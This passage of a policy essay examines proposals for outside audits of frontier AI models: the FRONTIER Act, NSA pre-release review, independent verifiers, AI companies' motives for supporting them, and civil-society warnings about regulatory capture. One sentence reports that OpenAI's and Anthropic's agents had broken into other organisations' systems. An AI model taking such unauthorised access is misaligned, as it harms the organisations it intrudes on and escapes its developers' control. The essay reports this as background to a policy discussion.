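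Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. The point about clearances is hard to rebut, because a private evaluator can ask a model how to make a weapon but may not know enough classified science to tell a dangerous answer from a plausible but wrong one. The NSA also knows about attacks by foreign governments that it cannot describe to METR or a consulting firm.

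Government review has two other advantages. The NSA doesn't need the developer's fees or goodwill, so it can report problems without losing future work. Because every developer covered by the bill would have to wait, a careful company would no longer lose a month of sales to a rival that skipped the review.

The bill would not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the review comes just before release and OpenAI never released the model most responsible. The missed-deadline rule could also let dangerous models through if the NSA had too few staff and several companies submitted models at once. The rule does stop officials from blocking a product by doing nothing, but requiring a public explanation and a short extension would be safer.

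The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It spies on foreign computer networks, so a model that is good at hacking may be useful to it. It might still reject a dangerous model, but outsiders would find it hard to check its decisions because much of the evidence would be secret. Security-cleared staff from another agency or a congressional committee could review a sample of those decisions.

An IVO could cover much of what the NSA would miss, because it could examine training, internal use and managers' decisions year-round. The NSA could concentrate on the weapons and hacking questions that require classified knowledge.

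### Why OpenAI and Anthropic support some of these measures

OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's support in September at a meeting with lawmakers. OpenAI had backed state laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment. Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Anthropic also endorsed California's law on frontier AI in 2025.

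A company that sincerely worries about AI has good reason to support such laws, because a law that binds every developer can assure each one that its rivals must follow the same rules, which voluntary policies cannot do.

But a company can also profit from supporting outside checks. Both companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems before OpenAI announced its support, and the public was worried. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters in the November midterm elections said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A company could therefore benefit from paying for a favourable report from a licensed outside auditor, even if it learned nothing new from the audit.

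Uniform rules are another attraction. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. A single set of rules is cheaper to follow, and fifty similar audits would waste the time of scarce experts. But Illinois already plans to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal audit law, which weakens this argument for overriding its law.

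The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal audits, because federal audits would not start until a year after enactment. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would start in mid-2028 at the earliest, about six months after the Illinois audits are due to begin. To avoid losing the Illinois audits in the meantime, Congress could let the state rules continue until the federal ones take effect.

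Supporting a moderate bill may also help companies avoid a stricter one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. An annual audit would burden a developer far less than either proposal. The FRONTIER Act would also allow federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders, each of which would have an expiry date.

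Some forms of verification can directly reduce a company's liability. Under an earlier draft of SB 813, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If that had cut the share of harm a company expected to pay from 10% to 5%, the month of repairs in the release example would have saved it $25 million instead of $50 million, giving it even less reason to wait. A strict verifier might have made up for this by insisting on the repairs, but a lenient one would have left the public worse off than having no verifier. Legislators removed the presumption, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it.

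Finally, regulation can protect large companies from smaller rivals. An audit that costs $1 million is trivial for OpenAI but might take half a start-up's yearly budget. As drafted, the American measures largely avoid this problem. Illinois exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from its audits, and the FRONTIER Act would require an IVO only for companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI. The detailed rules are more likely to cause the problem. If officials based the standards on the largest companies' procedures, a growing rival might have to hire hundreds of people to comply. The largest companies could also book most of the qualified verifiers.

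Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each of these reasons counts. A company's support for provisions that would burden it is more revealing. OpenAI has endorsed only parts of the FRONTIER Act. Its support would be stronger evidence of concern for the public if it also accepted large fines, emergency orders and IVOs it did not choose. The industry has not welcomed every rule. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, trade associations including TechCA opposed an early version of that bill, even though it regulated auditors rather than developers.

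### Warnings from the Center for Democracy and Technology

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties, supports outside assessment in principle. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a company misses, but cautions that it is very hard to design tests that reliably measure what they are supposed to. A legal deadline for an audit could therefore arrive before anyone knows how to do a good one.

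CDT also warned in September about regulatory capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast. Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees, which can happen without bribery. An IVO may have only four or five possible clients, hire people who used to work for them, and rely on them to explain how their systems work. After a few years, its staff may believe that whatever the companies do is normal. The government could be captured too if it depended on those IVOs to understand AI.

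California's law shows how difficult this is to avoid, because the working groups that help set its standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Officials need the engineers' knowledge, and those from one company may point out rules that would favour another. But the companies share an interest in rules that are easy to satisfy. Publishing each group's advice, with its members' employers and shareholdings, would make it easier to see who asked for what.

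Miranda Bogen, a co-author and former head of responsible AI strategy at Meta, adds that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". New York City's law requiring bias audits, for example, sets no penalty for a bad result. The FRONTIER Act is much stronger, because a sufficiently serious finding could stop a model's use. For lesser faults, the Act's effect would depend largely on whether the Under Secretary's rules forced developers to make the repairs that IVOs prescribed.

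CDT is also concerned that industry proposals mostly deal with catastrophic risk and may overlook harm to civil rights. In both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a model helped criminals steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 people in unconnected frauds, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold. A biased hiring tool would not count either, however many people it wrongly rejected.

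There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition. Experts on biological weapons are not the right people to judge a hiring tool, and an audit that tried to cover everything might examine nothing properly. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. But an auditor working inside a frontier developer may come across evidence of discrimination or addiction that no state regulator would otherwise see. The law could at least allow the auditor to pass it on.
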